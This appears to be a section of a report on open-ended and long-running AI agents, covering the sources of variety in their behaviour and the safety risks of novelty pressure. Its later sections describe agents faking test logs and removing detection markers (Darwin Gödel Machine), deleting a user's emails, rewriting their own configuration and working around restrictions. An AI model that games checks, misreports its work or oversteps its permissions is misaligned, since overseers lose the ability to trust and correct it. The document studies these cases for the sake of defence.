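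The transfers matter because a walker can get stuck in a habit that training on its own course never corrects. A walker that has learned to lift its legs over stumps, for example, may also walk better on flat ground. Wang and colleagues found the transfers essential to POET's results. POET solved many courses that walkers could not learn by training on them directly, or even by training on a sequence of courses leading straight to the hard one. The useful intermediate steps were often ones that nobody would have planned.

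But POET could only rearrange the kinds of obstacles its designers had supplied. *Enhanced POET* (2020) lists this limited range of problems as one reason the original fell short of its potential, along with weaknesses in the algorithm and the lack of a general measure of progress.

With a larger range of problems, difficulty alone is a poor guide to choosing tasks. Suppose an agent in a survival game succeeds at collecting wood 95% of the time, the same as last week. It still never succeeds at building an iron tool, but its success at collecting wood twice in a row has risen from 40% to 60%. An agent that chooses tasks by learning progress would pick the last one, although it barely differs from the first. OMNI, mentioned in the previous section, measures learning progress to find which tasks the agent can currently learn, and asks a language model which of those are worthwhile given what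 the agent can already do. In its designers' experiments, agents trained this way did better than agents given tasks chosen at random or by learning progress alone.

Hughes and colleagues explain that language models might be able to choose interesting tasks because they have learned what people find interesting from their training text. The weakness is that a fixed model keeps applying the same standard, so if one model chooses the tasks for a thousand agents, they may all develop in the same direction.

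### People who keep their agents varied

Human judgment is the obvious alternative. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (September 2026), Lai, Woemmel and colleagues studied how people apply it on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people configure them. They collected 13.5 million posts and comments from nearly five months and focused on 30,076 agents that had posted regularly.

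Most agents had a narrow range. The average distance between two posts by the same agent in the same week was 0.49, compared with 0.79 for Reddit users. Unrelated posts are typically 0.89 apart. During an agent's first four weeks, the distance between its posts fell by about 0.013 a week. This decline is small compared with the difference between agents and people, much as it was in the laboratory conversations of Kong and colleagues. Among agents observed for at least four weeks, 65% narrowed, but only 13% narrowed significantly in the statistical sense. About one agent in eight ranked in the top fifth both for its own variety and for its difference from other agents.

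Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53 to find out what they were doing. Owners whose agents produced varied output supplied broad material and changed it when the output became repetitive. One gave his agent books and long conversations on many subjects instead of a narrow task. Another started with food affordability and widened the topic to finance after the agent kept responding to the same things. A third, whose agent stood out from the others, supplied theology, an invented religion and the biology of slugs.

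In the survey, 69% of owners of more varied agents judged their agent partly by its originality, compared with 39% of the rest. Both groups noticed repetition and intervened about equally often, but they changed different things:

| Most recent change | Owners of more varied agents | Owners of less varied agents |
|---|---|---|
| Model settings, tools or information sources | 39% | 6% |
| Stored context, memory or reflection | 18% | 47% |

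The study cannot show that new sources keep an agent varied or that adjusting its memory does not, because nobody assigned the practices at random. Owners may adjust an agent's memory because it has already become repetitive. The agents also ran on different models, a narrow job reduces variety by itself, and some owners may have written posts themselves. The survey covered only agents that were already more distinctive than average, and 19% of the people contacted gave usable answers. With around 30 questions, some differences will look significant by chance. All 11 interviewees were men, and most had technical backgrounds.

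The study shows that some deployed agents stay varied for weeks, which the closed-loop experiments could not show. It also found that in communities with more of these agents, everyone else's posts were slightly more varied, although the estimate was barely distinguishable from zero. Some owners did not want variety. One valued consistency because he did not want his agent to surprise him, which is a good reason not to intervene.

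### Choosing a source of variety

| Source | What it adds | Main weakness | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh data | Facts the agent could not have produced | The agent may handle new facts in the same old way | Weak: the radio agents had daily news and still became repetitive |
| Human direction | New aims, and a judgment of what is worth doing | It takes continuing attention, and people differ in how much they care | Moderate: the Moltbook owners, but without a controlled comparison |
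| Self-made tasks | A large supply of problems matched to the agent's ability | The range of possible tasks may be narrow, and the reward open to exploitation | Strongest for simulated worlds: POET's and OMNI's comparisons |

Fresh data is the easiest of the three to supply, but it works only if the agent has to do something different with it. The random passages that Kong and colleagues inserted into their conversations had no lasting effect, perhaps because nothing depended on them. A changed customer requirement is more useful than another news feed because the agent's old solution will no longer work.

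Letting an agent make its own tasks works well when a computer can check the work, as with the programming problems described earlier. For writing or research, a person should choose the general direction and let the agent generate tasks within it. In a short weekly review, the person could read a sample of the agent's work, drop one topic that has stopped producing anything, and add one source from outside the agent's current subjects.

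## Whether pressure toward novelty makes agents unsafe, and how to limit it

An agent that avoids stagnation keeps doing things its operator has not seen before, and some of them may be harmful. Researchers who study open-ended systems argue that this makes such systems harder to keep safe than ordinary ones. The argument is sound but limited, and novelty pressure was probably not the main cause of the incidents recorded so far.

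### Creativity against control

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish what a designer wants from what the search rewards and what the resulting agent pursues. In ordinary training, the reward closely matches the goal, so a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the reward is a guess about which pressures will eventually produce something good. Their main example is biological evolution, which selected only for survival and reproduction but produced human intelligence among many other results. It also gave people drives that can now work against survival. In rich countries, more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

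A designer who pushes agents toward novelty has only indirect influence over what they produce, much like someone who regulates an economy. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine a society where scientists study whatever they like and share everything, and another where an agency assigns their topics and restricts what they can tell each other. The free society would discover more, including better weapons. Nobody knows which arrangement between these extremes best balances benefit against risk.

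Attempts to steer living systems have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape the products of an open-ended process afterward. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia damaged ecosystems without solving the intended problem.

Ecoffet and colleagues don't consider every departure from the original incentives a failure, since much of what people value came from pursuing more than reproduction. They make few confident recommendations because there has been little research on the subject. One experiment they propose is easy to adapt to a long-running agent: the agent runs for a while, then is copied, and the copies continue with different random seeds. If the copies soon behave very differently, testing one is a poor way to predict what the others will do.

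### Why a safety check goes out of date

Sheth and colleagues make a related argument about time. Let h(A) be the harm that a product or behavior A causes, and let M(t) be what an observer has learned by time t. The estimated risk is

R(t, A) = E[h(A) | M(t)].

A check made at time t passes behavior A′ if its risk is no more than some limit ε. The check fails to cover the future if, for some later behavior A*,

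R(t, A′) ≤ ε and R(t, A*) > ε.

Suppose the operator accepts an expected harm of up to $10 per action. An agent drafts replies to customers, and one draft in 100 contains a mistake that costs $100 to fix. The expected harm is $1 per draft, so the agent passes the safety check. Three months later, it has learned to issue refunds by itself, and one refund in 100 is a mistake that costs $5,000. Its error rate hasn't changed, but the expected harm is now $50 per refund, which exceeds the limit, and the original check covered only drafts.

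The formula captures only part of the worry behind it. Both risks are estimated at time t, so the formula describes an observer who could already have worked out that refunds would be too risky. A worse case is an observer who wrongly estimates a low risk because the later behavior is too unfamiliar to judge.

Novel behavior can be harmless. An agent might invent a recipe that nobody could have predicted and that is safe to eat. But novelty makes old tests less informative. An agent rewarded for sales will probably keep doing what sells, so its behavior last month is some guide to next month. A novelty reward encourages the agent to depart from what it did last month, which makes its past behavior a weaker guide.

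### A theorem about exploring forever

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that a certain amount of exploration is eventually fatal. Their theorem concerns agents that are guaranteed to learn to act optimally wherever they find themselves. The value V of a policy is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting less and the maximum scaled to 1. V* is the highest value any policy could reach from the agent's current position. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment with computable probabilities,

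V* − V(π) → 0 with probability 1.

The standard measures V* from the agent's current position. If an agent falls into a trap where no action earns anything, V* is zero too, so the agent counts as optimal. The standard therefore does not penalize an agent for getting trapped.

The theorem also depends on Cohen and colleagues' No Heaven Assumption, under which no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Under these conditions, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is accessible as long as the agent keeps getting recognizable opportunities to bring it about with at least some fixed probability.

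If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world normally has some way to destroy itself. For example, an autopilot with enough control to fly a plane can probably also crash it.

The proof shows that such an agent must try everything:

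1. Suppose the agent keeps having the chance to press a red button, but at some point stops pressing it forever.
2. Imagine another world that matches the real one in every way, except that one more press would bring maximal reward forever.
3. The agent never makes that press, so it sees the same things and behaves the same way in both worlds.
4. In the imagined world, the agent keeps missing a value of 1, while the No Heaven Assumption keeps its actual value below 1. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the starting point.
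5. The agent must therefore keep pressing the button. If every press destroys it with probability of at least ε, the chance of surviving n separate presses is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero.

A similar result holds for agents that approach the optimum only on average over time.

### When exploration fades

With a 0.1% chance of ruin per exploratory act, an agent survives 1,000 acts with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The outlook changes if the agent explores less often as time goes on. In this table, each exploratory act still carries a 0.1% chance of ruin, but the agent explores on only some of its steps:

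| Chance of exploring at step t | Survives 1,000 steps | Survives 1 million steps | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 37% | Practically 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 99.0% | 0.005% | 0% |
| 1/t | 99.3% | 98.6% | 0% |
| 1/t² | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Exploration has to fade fast enough that the expected number of exploratory acts is finite. If the chance of exploring at step t is 1/t², an agent explores fewer than two times on average in its lifetime. If the chance is 1/t, the expected number is infinite and ruin is eventually certain, although it would take more than 10³⁰⁰ steps for the agent's chance of survival to fall to half. The theorem still applies to Inq, an earlier agent by Cohen and Hutter's group, because it tries everything infinitely often even though its chance of exploring falls to zero.

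The theorem does not apply directly to real agents, because they are not guaranteed to be optimal in every possible environment. The arithmetic does apply when an operator increases exploration each time an agent becomes repetitive. This rule can keep exploration above a fixed minimum, as in the 1% row. The number of exploratory acts then keeps growing, so the operator has to make each one safer.

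An agent that explores less over time can miss rewards that become available later. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plans perfectly under uncertainty. One action always earns ½. Another earns 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that it always earns 0. At the start, trying the uncertain action raises the expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the value of another try is at most about 0.455, so the agent should never try again. It will then miss the better action if that action starts earning 1 later. Cohen and colleagues think this behavior is reasonable, and some plateaus are also reasonable in a dangerous world.

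### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent called Mentee, which never chooses an exploratory action itself. At each step it either takes the action it expects to be best or lets a mentor choose. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it can learn only a finite amount, and its chance of deferring falls to zero. Over time, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and may do better.

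The test environment for Mentee was a ten-by-ten grid. Some cells gave rewards, and others were traps that cost 30 points at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee outscored the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of its steps.

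This guarantee covers only exploration. Mentee explores as safely as the mentor would, but its actions can still be disastrous when it is wrong about what is best. The mentor in the test also had perfect knowledge of the traps, which a human supervisor rarely has. If the mentor can recognize risky actions in time, Cohen and colleagues prefer to have the mentor veto them. They designed Mentee for cases where people avoid dangerous sequences of actions without being able to recognize them as dangerous.

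### Unintended solutions and faked tests

Researchers who evolve programs have long seen them do things nobody intended. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) is a fact-checked collection of such stories, including some where evolution exposed bugs the researchers did not know about. Ecoffet and colleagues cite it as evidence that evolution can satisfy a human-designed score in undesirable ways. A flawed score can cause this even without a reward for novelty. The collection also leaves out uneventful runs, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

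Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same problem. NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes reward hacking, where a model converges on an unintended solution that earns a high reward. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) introduces a test environment for coding agents in which cheating is easy. An agent can write the expected answers directly into its program or edit the files that test it, and it can do either without being rewarded for novelty.

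The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-editing coding agent described earlier, produced two kinds of false success. In one, an agent wrote a test command and a log of six passing tests without running anything. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, explains in its post *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that such logs stayed in the agent's context, so the agent later treated its changes as tested. Zhang and colleagues found that this fabrication tended to happen when the context was very long, so the most likely cause is a weakness in the language model.

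They then ran the system for 150 iterations to see whether it could stop the model from inventing tool use. The software added special markers whenever an agent used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had invented the tool use. An agent could score up to 2 points by avoiding invented tool use and actually using tools. One version scored 1.67 through genuine improvements. Another reached 2.0 after two changes to the original code by removing the markers, despite instructions not to touch them. The model still invented tool use, but the check could no longer detect it.

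Rewarding a score is enough to explain the second incident. Removing the markers earned a perfect score, so even a system that selected only for score would have kept that version. Spreading effort over an archive may have made the discovery more likely, but testing that would require a comparison run without the archive. The archive did help researchers detect the problem, because it recorded every change and showed where the markers had been removed.

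### Self-evolving groups that become less safe

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that a group of agents cannot keep improving itself, remain isolated from outside input and stay safe all at once. They represent safe behavior as a distribution π* over possible outputs. The group's initial settings Θ₀ contain information about π*, but in a closed loop no more arrives. A standard result in information theory then gives

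I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ),

where Θₜ is the state of all the agents after round t and I is mutual information. The group cannot regain information about safety once it has lost it. But the inequality allows the information to stay constant, so it does not prove that safety must decline.

Wang and colleagues also argue that sampling can leave rare safe behaviors out of the training data. A behavior with probability p is missing from N training examples with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If refusals of a rare, dangerous request make up 0.1% of what the group produces, 1,000 examples will include none about 37% of the time. They assume that a behavior fades when nothing similar appears in the training data. By this account, the group loses its safe behavior through narrowing, which is a form of stagnation.

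The researchers ran two kinds of system for 20 rounds, both based on the model Qwen3-8B. In one, an agent wrote questions and another learned to answer them through reinforcement learning. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. After each round, they attacked the models with 50 harmful requests designed to get past their safeguards, and tested the models' truthfulness on 817 questions.

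The reinforcement learning system's average harm score rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale. The vulnerability of the system with memory to attack increased more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster, perhaps because the agents repeated each other's mistakes in their summaries.

The decline was gradual and started from a model that already gave harmful answers under attack. Wang and colleagues blame isolation, not novelty pressure, and their proposed remedies include more random sampling and a regular supply of outside data. But they did not train a similar system on outside data for the same number of rounds, so they can't rule out that further training of any kind would have weakened the model's safeguards.

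They also describe alarming threads on Moltbook, the social network for agents. In one, agents added details to a plan for destroying civilization, and some called it a hypothetical analysis. These cases show that agents can encourage each other, but Moltbook is not a closed system because people configure its agents. Selected threads are also weak evidence of how agents usually behave.

### Instructions that disappear

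Some dangerous behavior has a simpler cause, such as a lost instruction. Sheth and colleagues describe a user who gave an OpenClaw agent access to a real inbox and told it to confirm before acting. When the context filled up, the harness compressed it and dropped that instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. The agent was still pursuing its original task, so its behavior can be explained without a reward for novelty.

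Agents can also change their own instructions. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new rules to its own configuration file. Nobody noticed for two weeks that its behavior had drifted. This is closer to open-ended change, but the immediate problem was that the agent had permission to rewrite the file.

In the live test by Shapira and colleagues, an agent had to keep some information confidential but had no tool for deleting an email. It disabled its email client instead, without properly checking that the information was gone. This seems to have happened because the agent lacked the right tool and misjudged what response was proportionate. Anthropic has also reported cases in which its models worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

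Training against loops might make such workarounds more common, but this is only a hypothesis. DeLoop teaches an agent to replace a repeated action with a later, different one. If the action kept failing because the agent lacked permission, the later action could be a way around the restriction, and the training would reinforce it. Training could also make workarounds less common, since agents trained with DeLoop gave a final answer sooner and might be more willing to stop. An operator can check by giving the agent, before and after training, tasks that it cannot complete without breaking a rule.

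### Stagnation can be unsafe too

Familiar actions can also be dangerous. If a routine action has a 0.1% chance of ruin, repeating it 1,000 times is as dangerous as trying 1,000 new actions that each carry the same risk. A clean record is limited evidence of safety, because an agent that performs the routine action 300 times still has a 74% chance of avoiding ruin.

A loop can also be the harmful behavior itself. Ecoffet and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a robot vacuum that is rewarded for collecting dirt, so it punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt forever. In a real but milder case, a Moltbook agent replied to a post calling on AIs to overthrow humanity by repeating the same compliment about software architecture several times, neither refusing nor engaging with the post.

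Preserving an agent's past behavior can also preserve its mistakes, because an agent stuck in its habits may ignore new facts. It might keep paying a supplier's old bank account after a warning that criminals control the account, or keep recommending a product after a recall.

A varied search can also find faults before release. The evolving programs helped their researchers by exposing unknown bugs, and the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed the markers revealed a weak check while it was still in a sandbox. This evidence is anecdotal and doesn't show that varied search finds more faults than ordinary testing, but it suggests that strong novelty pressure is best applied in a test environment.

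The limits below are listed in the order an operator should apply them, starting with those that prevent harm, followed by those that detect or repair it.

### Explore in a simulation first

Exploring in a test copy lets an agent make mistakes without harming anyone. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access. They found no evidence of malicious behavior, and the marker removal spoiled only an experimental score. This shows that isolation is practical for coding agents, but the researchers did not measure how much harm it prevented.

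Someone has to build a simulation and keep it up to date, and it will never match the real world exactly. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many near-term risks of open-ended search to come from failures in moving from simulation to the real world. They suggest training in a rough simulation and then testing in a more accurate one. For example, an email agent could first practice on invented customers, then handle a copy of last month's real mail with sending disabled.

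### Keep permissions out of the agent's reach

An agent can lose a written rule from its context, or it can ignore the rule. The inbox agent lost its instruction, while the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers despite being told to leave them alone. A mail server that required the user's confirmation for every deletion would have protected the inbox even after the agent lost the rule.

Shapira and colleagues studied agents that had no restrictions on their tools, but the agents' remote setup made it possible to grant access one service at a time, for example by letting an agent read a calendar but not change it. The permission settings, spending limits and off switch belong on a system the agent cannot edit.

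The code that scores the agent needs the same protection. Zhang and colleagues found that the agent cheated more often when it could see the functions that checked for invented tool use. They also suggest including a component that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system.

Tight permissions block some legitimate work, and a person has to approve exceptions. The permissions also need to cover indirect routes, since blocking the "delete" button achieves little if the agent can delete the same emails through a command line.

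### Reward novelty only among acceptable behaviors

A penalty for breaking rules may not be enough to keep a novelty bonus under control. If a forbidden action earns a bonus of 3 and costs a penalty of 2, the agent still gains 1. A filter avoids this:

reward = e + βi if the behavior is acceptable, and 0 otherwise,

where, as before, e is the task reward and βi is the weighted novelty bonus. If acceptable behavior can earn a negative reward, forbidden behavior must score lower still.

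A filter on rewards acts only after the agent has tried something, so irreversible actions have to be checked beforehand. Ecoffet and colleagues call this problem selective discovery and propose a test in which the goal is to find as many new ways as possible for a robot to move without ever trying one that hits a wall. Cohen and colleagues list related methods, such as taking only actions that probably let the agent return to its current state, or that probably lead to states similar to familiar ones.

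The evidence for this limit is mostly indirect. In Chromaria, a minimal criterion kept the creatures able to plant themselves while they diversified, but the experiment did not test safety. A strict filter will reject some strange but harmless ideas that could have led to useful ones. Novelty pressure also pushes an agent toward cases that are new to the filter, where the filter is most likely to be wrong, so people need to review samples of what the filter accepts.

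### Let the agent stop or ask

An agent will have little reason to ask for help if only finished tasks count. Suppose success earns 1 point, while both failure and a request for help earn 0. The agent then loses nothing by trying a workaround. If a justified request earns 0.6, the agent does better by asking unless its chance of success is above 60%. Breaking a restriction should earn less than failing, so that the agent never gains by risking it.

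Mentee is the best evidence that an agent can explore more safely and still get good results by asking a mentor for help, although it was tested in a small grid with a well-informed mentor. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents could carry out tasks on their own but did not reliably recognize when a task exceeded their competence, so it may help to have the harness trigger some of the requests for help. Cohen and colleagues list methods in which an agent asks when its situation is unlike any it knows, or when it will probably earn less reward than a set amount.

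Deferring to people takes up their attention. A coding agent that takes 2,000 steps a day and defers on 7% of them, as Mentee did, would ask 140 questions a day, and people would soon start approving them without reading them. The harness can group similar questions, and reviewers can mark the unnecessary ones so that the agent learns to ask less often.

### Retest after every change

Sheth and colleagues' argument implies that safety test results go out of date. The operator should repeat the tests after any change to the model, memory, instructions, tools or permissions, and at regular intervals in case the agent has changed something itself. Someone comparing configuration files every week would probably have noticed the nightly job's new rules sooner. Wang and colleagues' results also support regular testing, because the harm score rose gradually over many rounds.

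Detecting rare failures takes many of these tests. An agent that fails 0.1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing all of 1,000 independent tests. It takes about 3,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, and a later change to the agent may make those results obsolete. A practical compromise is to run a short test after small changes and the full set after larger ones, such as adding a tool that can spend money.

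The tests must also detect cheating. In *EvilGenie*, a language model that judged the agents' work was highly effective at this in clear cases, and adding held-out tests improved detection only slightly. Held-out tests still help show whether a skill works on new problems. The judge may be less reliable in ambiguous cases, so a person should review those.

### Keep versions to go back to

When a retest fails, the operator needs an earlier version to restore. The Darwin Gödel Machine's record of changes let researchers find the edit that had disabled their check. Wang and colleagues propose a system that automatically restores the last verified version when the agents drift too far, but they did not test it.

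Their measure of drift would be hard to use directly because nobody can specify the full distribution of safe outputs, so they suggest comparing the agents with the original model instead. But useful learning also moves an agent away from the original model, so a threshold tight enough to prevent harm would also undo progress. Failed safety tests are a clearer reason to roll an agent back.

Saved versions take up storage, and rolling back to one discards whatever the agent has learned since. The saved versions must also go back to before the problem began. If an unwanted rule goes unnoticed for two weeks, as in the reported OpenClaw case, every version in a week of backups will already contain it. Restoring the agent also does not undo its actions, such as sending emails, and recovering a deleted inbox requires a separate backup of the inbox.
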